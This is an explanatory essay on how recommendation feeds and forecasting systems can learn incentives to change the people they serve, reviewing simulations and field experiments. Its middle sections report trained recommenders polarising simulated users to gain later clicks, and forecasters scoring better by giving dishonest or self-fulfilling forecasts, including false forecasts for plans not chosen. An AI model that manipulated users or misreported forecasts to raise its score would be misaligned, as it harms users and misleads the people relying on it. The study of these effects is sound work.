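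The rule gives sensible results in the paper's example of a feed. The reader's original opinions affect her clicks, but the feed can't change the past, so it has no control incentive on them. The posts can change her later opinions, which in turn affect her clicks, so the feed could have a control incentive on those opinions. If sensational posts also ruined her sleep, but her sleep had no effect on her clicks, the feed would have no control incentive on her sleep. An assessor looking only for incentives would miss that harm.

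Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams don't compare the strength of different incentives, and that using them requires already knowing the causal relationships. In practice, the result therefore depends mostly on step 3, because an effect that nobody thought to draw can't appear on any chain. The diagrams also can't distinguish a learned incentive from an aim of the model's own. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines what it means for an agent to bring about an outcome intentionally, and its condition on the arrows for intention is the same as the one for control incentives.

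Fixing tomorrow's tastes, as the engineers did above, removes the chain. Everitt and colleagues would do this by scoring the feed on clicks predicted from the reader's original tastes, the safeguard discussed earlier. Besides its practical weakness, this safeguard can serve the reader poorly. If she becomes interested in politics for reasons of her own, a feed that follows her old tastes will keep showing her very little of it.

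### Incentives that training can hide

A diagram shows what would raise a system's score, but the system can act on that only if its training can discover it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that change the data they later receive. For example, a feed measured on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its readers more predictable. Their terms distinguish several things that people often confuse.

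An incentive for a behaviour is present if that behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than by chance. Otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, a feed has an incentive to drive away people who are harder to predict than others. If the training method never registers who comes back, that incentive stays hidden. Even if the incentive is revealed, the feed may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which posts drive people away.

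In these terms, a learned incentive is one that training has revealed to the system and that the system pursues, although its owner never asked for it. Hiding an incentive from a system is often deliberate and useful. For example, machine learning researchers routinely withhold test questions from a model during training so that it can't raise its score by memorising them. But an engineer who doesn't know that some feature of the training hides an incentive may expose the incentive by removing that feature while trying to improve something else.

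It is hard to tell why a system doesn't pursue an incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that they could expect any learner to act on an incentive its training had revealed.

In one test, the learner forecasts two random numbers in every round and tries to keep its squared error low. Both numbers average zero. The second always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ² in some rounds and is exactly zero in others, depending on what the learner did in the round before:

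if the last forecast of the second number was above 0.5, the first number is now exactly 0

otherwise, the first number now has variance σ²

The intended answer is to forecast zero for both. But the learner can cheat by forecasting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number. This raises its expected squared error by about 0.25 in each round and lowers it by σ² in the next, so it reduces the total error whenever σ² is above 0.25.

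Ordinary training almost never found the trick, because it adjusts each forecast to reduce the error in the current round, where zero is always best. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning systems. It trains many learners side by side and compares them at regular intervals. The worst 20% copy the settings and learned parameters of learners in the best 20%, and then all the learners' settings change slightly at random.

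The performance measure was still squared error, but in large populations the learners now often forecast more than 0.5. A learner that drifts above 0.5 by chance makes its own next round easier, so it scores well when the learners are compared, and the procedure copies it. This was more likely in larger populations, which contain more outliers, and with shorter intervals between comparisons, which make selection more frequent.

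The learner in this test consists of two adjustable numbers, its two forecasts, so it has no way to represent a plan or an aim. Selection between such simple learners is still enough to produce an incentive, which is good evidence that a learned incentive doesn't require a model with a goal of its own.

The other unit test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, and receives these rewards:

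| | It cooperated last round | It defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| It defects now | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| It cooperates now | 0 | −1 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, so it passes the test if it defects. It fails if it cooperates, because it is then giving up reward now to change its later circumstances, as the feed did with the sensational item.

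Ordinary learners passed again, but large populations under population-based training often failed. Further experiments pointed to two separate causes. One is that the outer selection rewards results over a longer period than the learner is trained to optimize. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer procedure that added up rewards over each interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round.

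The other cause is a misleading correlation, which needs no outer selection. It can arise when a learner judges each move by its average past reward, without seeing what it did in the previous round. If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Cooperation can then look as good as defection. With Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, 10 of 30 runs ended up cooperating most of the time. This result is weaker than the others because it occurred only when the researchers chose starting conditions that favoured it.

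Both causes are a problem for anyone who hopes to make a feed safe by scoring it on today's clicks alone. The short period hides the incentive only if no other part of the process, such as a monthly choice between versions, works over a longer one. (Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment. It greatly reduced the failures in the unit tests.)

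### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then built a small simulation of a news service, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more loyal to the service if the top article interests them, and their interest in its topic grows simply because they saw it. The second effect is based on a finding from psychology that people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before.

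Researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, starting from the same random conditions. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks, and population-based training selected only for accuracy. With this selection, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests drifted further and the mix of users changed sooner. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

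A recommender might change its users more just because it is more accurate, so the fair comparison is between equally accurate recommenders. Selection was associated with less change in users below about 60% accuracy and more change above it. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. The pattern held as long as the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests did. Context swapping did not help here.

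### User tampering

In those experiments, the selection step favored long-term results. Reinforcement learning can do this directly, by adding up rewards over a whole sequence of actions. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines what such a system can gain by changing a reader's opinions.

In one example, two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the photographs. The feed has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A realistic diagram therefore needs a circle for interests that the feed can't observe. Since articles can change those interests, a chain runs from the recommendation through the reader's interests to later clicks.

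Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if the system would gain by influencing people's interests. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations never changed anyone's interests. This is close to the test Kenton and colleagues use for adaptation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user clicks left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1. Each right-wing article the system shows her makes her more likely to click left-wing ones later, up to a probability of 0.75. Left-wing articles likewise make right-wing users more likely to click right-wing ones. They based these reactions on research in which exposure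 to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

After training, the system followed a clear sequence with partisan users on either side. For roughly the first quarter of the articles, it tested what the user liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which she seldom clicked. By the second half she was keener on her own side's articles, and the system showed her those. It did the same with partisan users it hadn't encountered in training, but not with centrists, on whom the tactic had no effect.

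The calculation is similar to the one for the two-day feed. The system loses 0.3 expected clicks by showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one. With 15 articles still to come, it gains clicks overall if this raises her chance of clicking each of them by more than 0.02.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote a simple policy for comparison, which picks sources at random for the first ten articles and then stays with whichever has done best. It earned similar rewards, though it wasn't designed to polarise anyone, but the trained system still learned the tampering strategy each time they retrained it. A company might lose little by ruling out such strategies, but it can't expect training to avoid them just because the gain is small.

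### What the simulations leave open

In both studies, the researchers decided in advance how users would react, so we can't learn from the simulations whether real readers change in these ways, by how much, or for how long. Krueger and colleagues call their news service an extremely crude representation of reality. Their experiments do test the training method, because they changed only the method and kept the simulated world the same. The comparison between methods doesn't depend on the users being lifelike, although the size of the effect does.

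It is also unclear how easily a commercial system would find such strategies. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately used a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy, so their experiment shows which policy is best in a small artificial world. A real feed chooses among a vast number of posts, for readers who also have friends, jobs and other sources of news. The useful pattern may be too faint to learn in that setting, and finding out will require experiments with real readers.

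We also cannot identify the cause from the behaviour alone. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to encourage them to manipulate users' political beliefs. Here the owner intends the manipulation, but from outside it could look much like the tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans found without rewarding it. Sparr presents the thesis as a warning about future uses, not as proof that anyone is doing this now.

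### When the system only forecasts

Even a system that only makes forecasts and is scored on accuracy can gain by changing people or events, because people act on its forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

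Suppose a system announces a probability p that some event will happen, and the announcement moves the true probability q to

q = 0.2 + 0.6p

If the system announces a probability p, the event's chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6p, which ranges from 20% when it announces 0 to 80% when it announces 1. Only a forecast of 0.5 matches the chance it produces, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. An honest forecaster would have to give this self-consistent forecast.

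Now score the system on its squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The expected error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p)

The expected squared error is 0.25 for the honest forecast of 0.5, which is the highest for any forecast, and 0.20 for a forecast of 0 or 1. A system that minimises its error will therefore announce that the event is impossible or certain. The announcement will push the event's probability to 20% or 80%, so the forecast will be wrong by 20 percentage points either way.

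To see why, split the expected error into two parts:

expected error = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when q is 0.5. With the honest forecast, the first part is zero and the second is 0.25, because the event is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Announcing 1 raises the first part to 0.04 but cuts the second to 0.16. The system scores better because it has made the event easier to predict, just as the recommenders made their users easier to predict.

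This extreme result occurs only when the influence is strong enough. If the forecast moved the true probability by less than half as much as the forecast differs from 0.5, the best forecast in this example would be 0.5. But weaker influence usually still produces some exaggeration. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. If that chance is 60% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by one percentage point for every five that the forecast rises, the self-consistent forecast is 62.5%. The forecast with the lowest expected error is 66.7%, at which the true chance is 63.3%.

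*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, there are cases in which the only self-consistent forecast isn't the best-scoring one. A strictly proper scoring rule is one that gives an honest forecaster the best expected score when the forecast has no effect on the event. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the self-consistent and best-scoring forecasts almost never coincide, except possibly where a forecast gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

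When a forecast of a yes-or-no event is scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most the strength of the forecast's influence on the event times the forecast's distance from 50%. If changing the forecast changes the event's probability by at most a tenth as much, the best-scoring forecast is off by no more than five percentage points. An assessor can use this limit to judge roughly whether the problem deserves attention. A special scoring rule can make this error arbitrarily small for events with two outcomes, but it has to make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. No rule can do this when there are three or more outcomes.

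### Retraining and selection lead to different forecasts

Whether a real system behaves like this depends on how its owner trains it. Suppose the forecaster in the first example starts by announcing 0, and the company retrains it after each round to match how often the event happened. The event happens 20% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.2. That forecast raises the frequency to 32%, the next forecast of 0.32 raises it to 39.2%, and the forecasts continue to rise towards 0.5. Each round of retraining treats the latest data as fixed, so it never rewards the system for making events more predictable.

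Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and small changes in the model have only small effects on people. Without those conditions, retraining may never reach one. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, in their setting, a stable forecast is honest, and that several common training methods lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts.

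Suppose the company instead runs forecasters in 20 cities, each affecting events in its own city, and every month replaces the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Forecasters that announce 0 or 1 have an expected error of 0.20, so over time they will replace the ones that announce 0.5. As in the unit tests, the measure of error is the same under both methods, so an assessor who knows only that a company "optimises for accuracy" can't tell whether to expect forecasts of 0.5 or forecasts of 0 or 1.

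Honest forecasts can also do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while its readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the response they assume, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent, meaning that publishing each one makes it accurate. The newspaper could honestly print any of them, and its choice would largely decide whether the bank survives. The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so the AI scores equally well whether its forecast keeps the bank safe or probably causes its collapse. A dishonest forecast that a run is certain would score even better, because it makes a run 94.6% likely and so has an expected error of only 0.054.

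Checking forecasts against outcomes would not catch a self-fulfilling forecast of 90%, because the predicted event would follow it 90% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that a predictor can actively shape the data and still make predictions that no feasible computation can distinguish from the true outcomes. The auditor also needs to know what would have happened without the forecast. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues omits this case because it compares one deployed model with another, never with having no model.

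A forecast can change events without the system gaining from the change. Krueger and colleagues describe a case where asthma patients appeared to have a low risk from pneumonia because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on that prediction and treated them less, more of them would fall seriously ill, and the prediction would turn out wrong. The harm would lower the system's score, so it would be the result of an error and not of an incentive. A helpful effect can also lower the score. If the makers of a collision alarm scored it only on whether the crashes it predicted took place, every driver who braked in time would count against it.

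### Forecasts about the option not taken

Decision-support systems often forecast the result of each of several options, and the person in charge picks one. Nobody ever finds out whether the forecasts for the rejected options were right, so a system could influence the choice through wrong forecasts in a way that it couldn't if it made only a single forecast.

Suppose a commander asks a system how likely two plans are to succeed. Plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has a 5% chance. If the system reports both accurately, the commander chooses A, and the system's expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it reports 0% for A and an accurate 5% for B, the commander chooses B. Failure is then almost certain and so easy to predict, and the expected error falls to 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. The false forecast for A adds nothing to the system's error because nobody tries A.

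*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) credits Othman and Sandholm with proving in 2010 that a decision-maker can't rely on such forecasts to take the best action. The paper argues that using several competing forecasters can overcome the problem. Another known solution is to choose at random occasionally, giving every option some chance, so that any forecast might be tested. Random choice is hard to accept when the options are military strikes or medical treatments. Without a check of this kind, the commander's records would contain only the forecasts for plans she carried out, and in this example those forecasts would look excellent.

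## How to test whether a recommendation feed changes its users

Researchers can run randomized experiments on news feeds that no army would allow on its target lists, because little usually depends on which of two posts appears first. These experiments show that feeds can affect whom people follow and what they think about current events. They haven't yet shown that any feed has learned to change its readers because doing so raises its score.

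### How a feed ranks posts

A feed like X's first narrows a huge pool of posts to a manageable number of candidates. It then ranks these by a weighted sum of the responses a model predicts from the reader. The feed records what it showed and how the reader responded, and engineers use these records to retrain the model.

People choose the weights that are applied to the predictions a model learns to make in training. In the code that Twitter (now X) published in spring 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. A 1% chance of that last outcome added 0.75 to a post's score, more than the 0.5 added by a like that was certain to happen.

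The records used to train a feed cover only posts the feed has already shown, so each round of training builds on earlier selections. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analysed a mathematical model of a recommender designed as if users' tastes were fixed, even though its recommendations gradually change them. In this model, the more the recommender repeats what has already worked instead of trying other things, the more it can polarise its users.

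### Facebook's change of weights in 2018

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. The Wall Street Journal later obtained internal documents that described how it scored posts. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30, before adjustments for how close the poster and the person responding were. A post with a 2% chance of a substantial comment (0.6 points) therefore scored higher than one with a 50% chance of a like (0.5 points).

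Angry posts attract comments, and Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it had begun to reach more people, according to the Wall Street Journal's 2021 reports. One party in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Staff hadn't set out to reward anger, and some proposed removing the ranking boost for posts that were likely to be widely reshared. Facebook removed it for posts about politics and health in 2020, but Zuckerberg resisted extending the change if it would greatly reduce the interaction the company was trying to increase.

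The change was hard to reverse partly because the company judged new versions of the feed by the same interactions that the weights rewarded, so a fix that reduced anger could look like a failure. But some of the anger did not increase engagement. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had counted an angry emoji as five likes, then lowered its weight in steps to zero. Company data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before.

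### Why records of behaviour are not enough

Suppose that in January fitness videos make up 10% of a woman's feed, and she finishes half of them. By June they make up 40%, and she still finishes half. She now finishes four times as many fitness videos, but only because the feed shows her four times as many.

If a user finished 70% of the fitness videos her feed showed her in June, up from a smaller share early in the year, her interest in fitness might have grown. The feed might have caused that, or she might have joined a gym in March. The software might also have become better at picking the fitness videos she already liked. The records would look the same in all three cases, because they don't include what she would have done with a different feed.

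If people start watching more fitness videos, an experiment can test whether the feed changed what they want or whether they joined a gym or were simply shown more of these videos. Researchers could show extra fitness videos to a random half of a large group of users for a month, then show everyone the same mix. About as many people would join gyms in each half, so neither gym membership nor the supply of videos would explain a later difference between the halves. If those who had seen the extra videos still finished more fitness videos, the feed would have caused a preference shift, meaning a change in what people want.

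Users might welcome the way a feed changes them, so researchers also need to ask them about it. *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) proposes using psychology questionnaires that measure how far people feel they act on their own values and how easily others control them. The paper has no data on any recommender, but an experimenter could add such questions to the surveys before and after a trial.

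One attempt to use records alone shows how much they leave open. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, asked whether Amazon's book recommendations had made it harder for readers to change their preferences between 1998 and 2018. His measure, called Barrier-to-Exit, came from earlier work by Rakova and Chowdhury. For each reader and type of book, it works as follows:

1. Multiply each rating by how well the book fits the category, and add up the results for each period.
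2. Calculate the reader's usual range, which is the average of recent periods plus or minus two standard deviations.
3. Find each time the reader goes from above this range to below it, and add up the scores from the periods in between.

For example, a reader who passes through three periods with scores of 12, 9 and 6 as she moves away from thrillers has a barrier of 27, the sum of the scores. If she had passed through only the second period, her barrier would be 9.

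The data contained about 51 million ratings by about 15 million people, of whom 50,626 had changed their preferences in this sense. Rystrøm found a highly statistically significant rise in the barrier over time, after allowing for how many books people rated and for differences between readers and categories. He warned that samples this large make even small effects significant, and that ratings are only a rough substitute for the purchase and browsing data that Amazon's software uses.

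The study also had no comparison group without recommendations, so a larger catalogue or a change in who writes reviews could have produced the same trend. The measure covers only people who moved away from a category, so the results would exclude any reader whom the recommendations had kept there permanently.

Rystrøm also describes a 2014 study of MovieLens, a noncommercial film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. The recommendations users received became slightly less varied over time, but less so for users who followed them than for those who ignored them. We would expect the opposite if following the recommendations were the main cause of the narrowing.

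### Four ways to audit a feed

| Design | What researchers do | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of logs | Study records of what people saw and did | Trends over many years and millions of people | What people would have done with another feed |
| Scripted accounts | Run automated accounts that behave in a fixed way | How the feed responds to that behaviour | Effects on people, since the accounts have no tastes to change |
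| Randomised feeds | Assign real users to different feeds by chance | The effect of one whole feed compared with another | Which part of the feed caused the effect |
| Browser-side reranking | Reorder posts on users' own computers, at random | The effect of one kind of post, without the company's permission | Use on phones, and how the company's own model would adapt |

In 2021, The Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 scripted accounts on TikTok. Each had an assigned interest, which it revealed only by lingering on certain videos. One account lingered on sad videos, and soon 93% of the videos it received were about sadness or depression. This is good evidence that viewing time alone can fill a feed with one subject. Because the accounts were scripted, the test didn't measure how such a feed affects a person, or whether a person would have kept watching.

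Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tested YouTube's recommendations using bots that first watched the same videos as a real person had. Some bots then kept watching what that person had watched next, while others chose only from YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos, especially when they had started from the history of a heavy viewer of partisan content. Those viewers' own choices seemed to account for what they watched more than the recommendations did.

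### What engagement ranking selects

Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the posts at the top of each of 806 users' ranked feeds and the newest posts from accounts each user followed. The users then rated the posts.

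In the ranked feed, 62% of political posts expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest political posts. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the ranked political posts and 38% of the newest. People said the ranked political posts made them feel worse about their opponents. They slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but they didn't prefer the ranked political posts to the newest ones.

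The researchers then reordered the posts by what each user said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it also tended to remove posts from the other political side, so a company that switched to stated preferences might create a new problem. The study shows a gap between what people respond to and what they want at a single moment. The researchers didn't follow people to see whether the ranked feed changed them.

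### Switching the algorithm off

Academics working with Meta ran the largest experiments on lasting change around the 2020 US election. In one, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those who switched used the platforms less and saw noticeably different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

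Two companion experiments on Facebook, each with about 23,000 people, also found no detectable effect on attitudes. One removed reshared posts, which reduced the amount of political news people saw and their knowledge of it. The other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and none of eight measures of political attitudes changed significantly.

These are strong results for the question tested, because the samples were large and Meta could control what people saw. They make it unlikely that three months of a different feed would have greatly changed the politics of people who had already used the platform for years. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the comparison feed may not have been Meta's usual one.

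### Switching it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching users from a chronological feed to a ranked one and the reverse. In summer 2023 they recruited active American users of X, without the company's cooperation, and randomly assigned them to the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological one, paying them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so some people switched in each direction and others stayed where they were. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

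For people who had started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on had several effects:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

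An index of all the policy and current-events questions moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, about enough to take someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. Party identification, hostility towards the other party and wellbeing didn't change detectably. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of the political measures.

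The content of the two feeds differed a great deal. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological feed, while political activists supplied 27% and 22% respectively. Conservative posts made up a slightly larger share of political posts in the ranked feed.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off by whom people followed. People who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists. People who left it kept the accounts they already followed, so their chronological feed still showed those accounts' posts. As a check, the researchers looked at what everyone's chronological feed would have contained at the end of the experiment. It would have contained 60% more posts from conservative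 accounts for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. This check is close to the fitness experiment above because it compares people under the same ranking rule after their feeds have differed.

The X experiment also changes how we should read the results from Meta, because switching off a feed may not undo what years of using it have done. But it doesn't prove that Meta's feeds had a lasting effect. The platforms had different owners and content, and nobody has published an experiment that switched the algorithm on for Facebook users who had never had it.

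The asymmetry may have another explanation. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news, and may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure. Reweighting the groups to match on background did not change the results much, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that they can't rule out differences in personality. Most participants also self-reported whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and about 85% said they mostly or always had.

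### Changing only the hostile posts

Comparing a recommendation feed with a chronological one can't show which posts affect users, because the two feeds differ in too many ways. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed only the position of certain political posts. They asked 1,256 people who used X during the 2024 US presidential campaign to install a browser extension, which used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic acts. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down for some randomly chosen users and up for others, and left the order unchanged for comparison groups.

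Seeing fewer of these posts made people warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. Ranking can therefore affect hostility towards the other party, an effect that neither the Meta experiments nor the X experiment detected. The result doesn't show that X's own ranking has this effect, because the experiment deliberately made a sharper change than switching feeds would. The experiment ran for ten days, so it also doesn't establish how long the effect lasts.

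### Slow changes and small samples

A null result means that researchers didn't detect an effect, and how much that rules out depends on the size and length of the trial. With n people in each of two groups, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

For 600 people in each group, roughly the number in the X experiment who had started on the chronological feed, this is 0.16. Information about people's earlier views can lower the limit somewhat. Now suppose a feed moved opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a week. After seven weeks the difference would be 0.07, which would take about 3,200 people in each group to detect reliably. If the drift continued at the same rate for a year, it would reach about 0.5, which is a large change. (Effects found near the limit also tend to be overestimates, so the 0.12 for X may shrink in a larger study.)

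In its summary of the X study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that views on current issues can shift within weeks, while political identities may take much longer to change. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that feeds don't change identities at all. Only a longer trial could distinguish between the two.

Even a long trial can miss changes that affect everyone at once. If researchers move one reader to a different feed, her friends, newspapers and politicians still write for the old one. The Polish party changed its posts because Facebook had changed the ranking for millions of people, and no comparison between individual readers would have revealed that effect. Individual trials also barely test the retraining loop, since a few thousand people's responses make little difference to a model that learns from hundreds of millions of people.

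### Regulators and courts

In 2026, European regulators began to challenge how feeds choose posts, as well as features such as infinite scrolling. In February, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design is addictive. It considered the app's time limits too easy to dismiss and asked TikTok to phase out infinite scrolling, add effective breaks and adapt its recommender. In July, according to AP's *Facebook and Instagram ordered to dismantle design features EU calls addictive* (2026), the EU accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook people.

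The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (6 November 2026) describes "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image receives more and more of them. Officials told Martin (2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*) that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The officials had obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos, choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

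Chan (2026) reported in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for and to stop using viewing time. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can still respond before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue. Outside researchers can't yet check the Commission's testing methods, which it has kept secret so that platforms can't game them.

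American cases have mostly concerned harm to young people. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies had appealed by mid-July 2026 (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

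In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) lists terms that include daily time limits for children, no push notifications during school hours and stronger parental controls. Most of these terms leave the ranking score unchanged. The deal ended a trial that had begun the week before, so no jury decided whether Meta had deliberately made its platforms addictive.

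### Which explanation fits

Plain error explains little of this, because the patterns are systematic and go in the direction that an engagement score rewards. The owner's aim explains the pursuit of engagement, since people at the companies chose the weights. It also explains part of the anger on Facebook after managers learned of it and kept the weights because changing them would reduce interactions.

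The cause of X's political slant is still unclear. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects may depend on the owner's preferences, but they also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts before Elon Musk bought the company. Staff may have chosen the slant, or the model may have learned that such posts draw more responses.

A learned incentive is the best explanation for the hostile posts that Milli and colleagues found. Readers didn't prefer hostility, there is no sign that anyone asked for it, and a model trained to predict replies would probably favour it. But this is an incentive to select certain posts. There is still no evidence that a real feed has learned to change its readers to get later clicks, as the simulated recommenders did. On X, people who switched to the ranked feed used it more and followed new accounts, but nobody has tested whether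 the software would have ranked posts differently if its choices had no effect on whom people followed. None of these experiments is evidence that a model has a goal of its own.

Platforms already hold some of the data that could answer the remaining questions. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review of the account of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. He belonged to a control group of about 10% of users from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports a related allegation in New York's lawsuit, that TikTok gave thousands of people a version of its feed-reset tool that did nothing. Comparisons like these could reveal slow effects on a scale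 that academics can't match. Companies should publish the comparisons they have already made, but withholding protection from children is a bad way to produce more.

To tell whether a system learned an incentive or was pursuing its owner's aim, investigators would need the history of the weights, along with the messages and test results that staff saw when they approved each change. Researchers would also need records of every post shown, the model's predictions for it, and which posts the software chose at random, to tell whether users' tastes changed or only what the feed showed them. According to Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, the Commission has also been investigating access to public posts at TikTok, but such access would not include most of these records.

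The most direct test of a learned incentive would be to train two initially identical copies of a model, giving one no credit for later engagement caused by its influence on readers. The company would run the copies in separate but comparable sets of regions for a year or more, retraining each on its own. If readers changed more under the ordinary copy, and the gap grew with each round of training, the feed would have learned to increase engagement by changing them.

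## How to test what an advertising system decides for itself

Anyone with a credit card can test an advertising system by buying two ads that differ in one detail and comparing who sees them, whereas outsiders can seldom rerun a feed with one part changed. Ads are also simpler to analyse because advertisers bid for each placement.

### How an ad auction works

Whenever there is room to show someone an ad on Facebook or Instagram, Meta holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

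total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

Meta's ad auction combines a bid, an estimated action rate and a quality score into a total for each ad, and the ad with the highest total wins. The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a result, such as a click. The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely a particular person is to click, similar to the predictions that rank posts in a feed. The quality score is Meta's estimate of how good the ad's text and images are.

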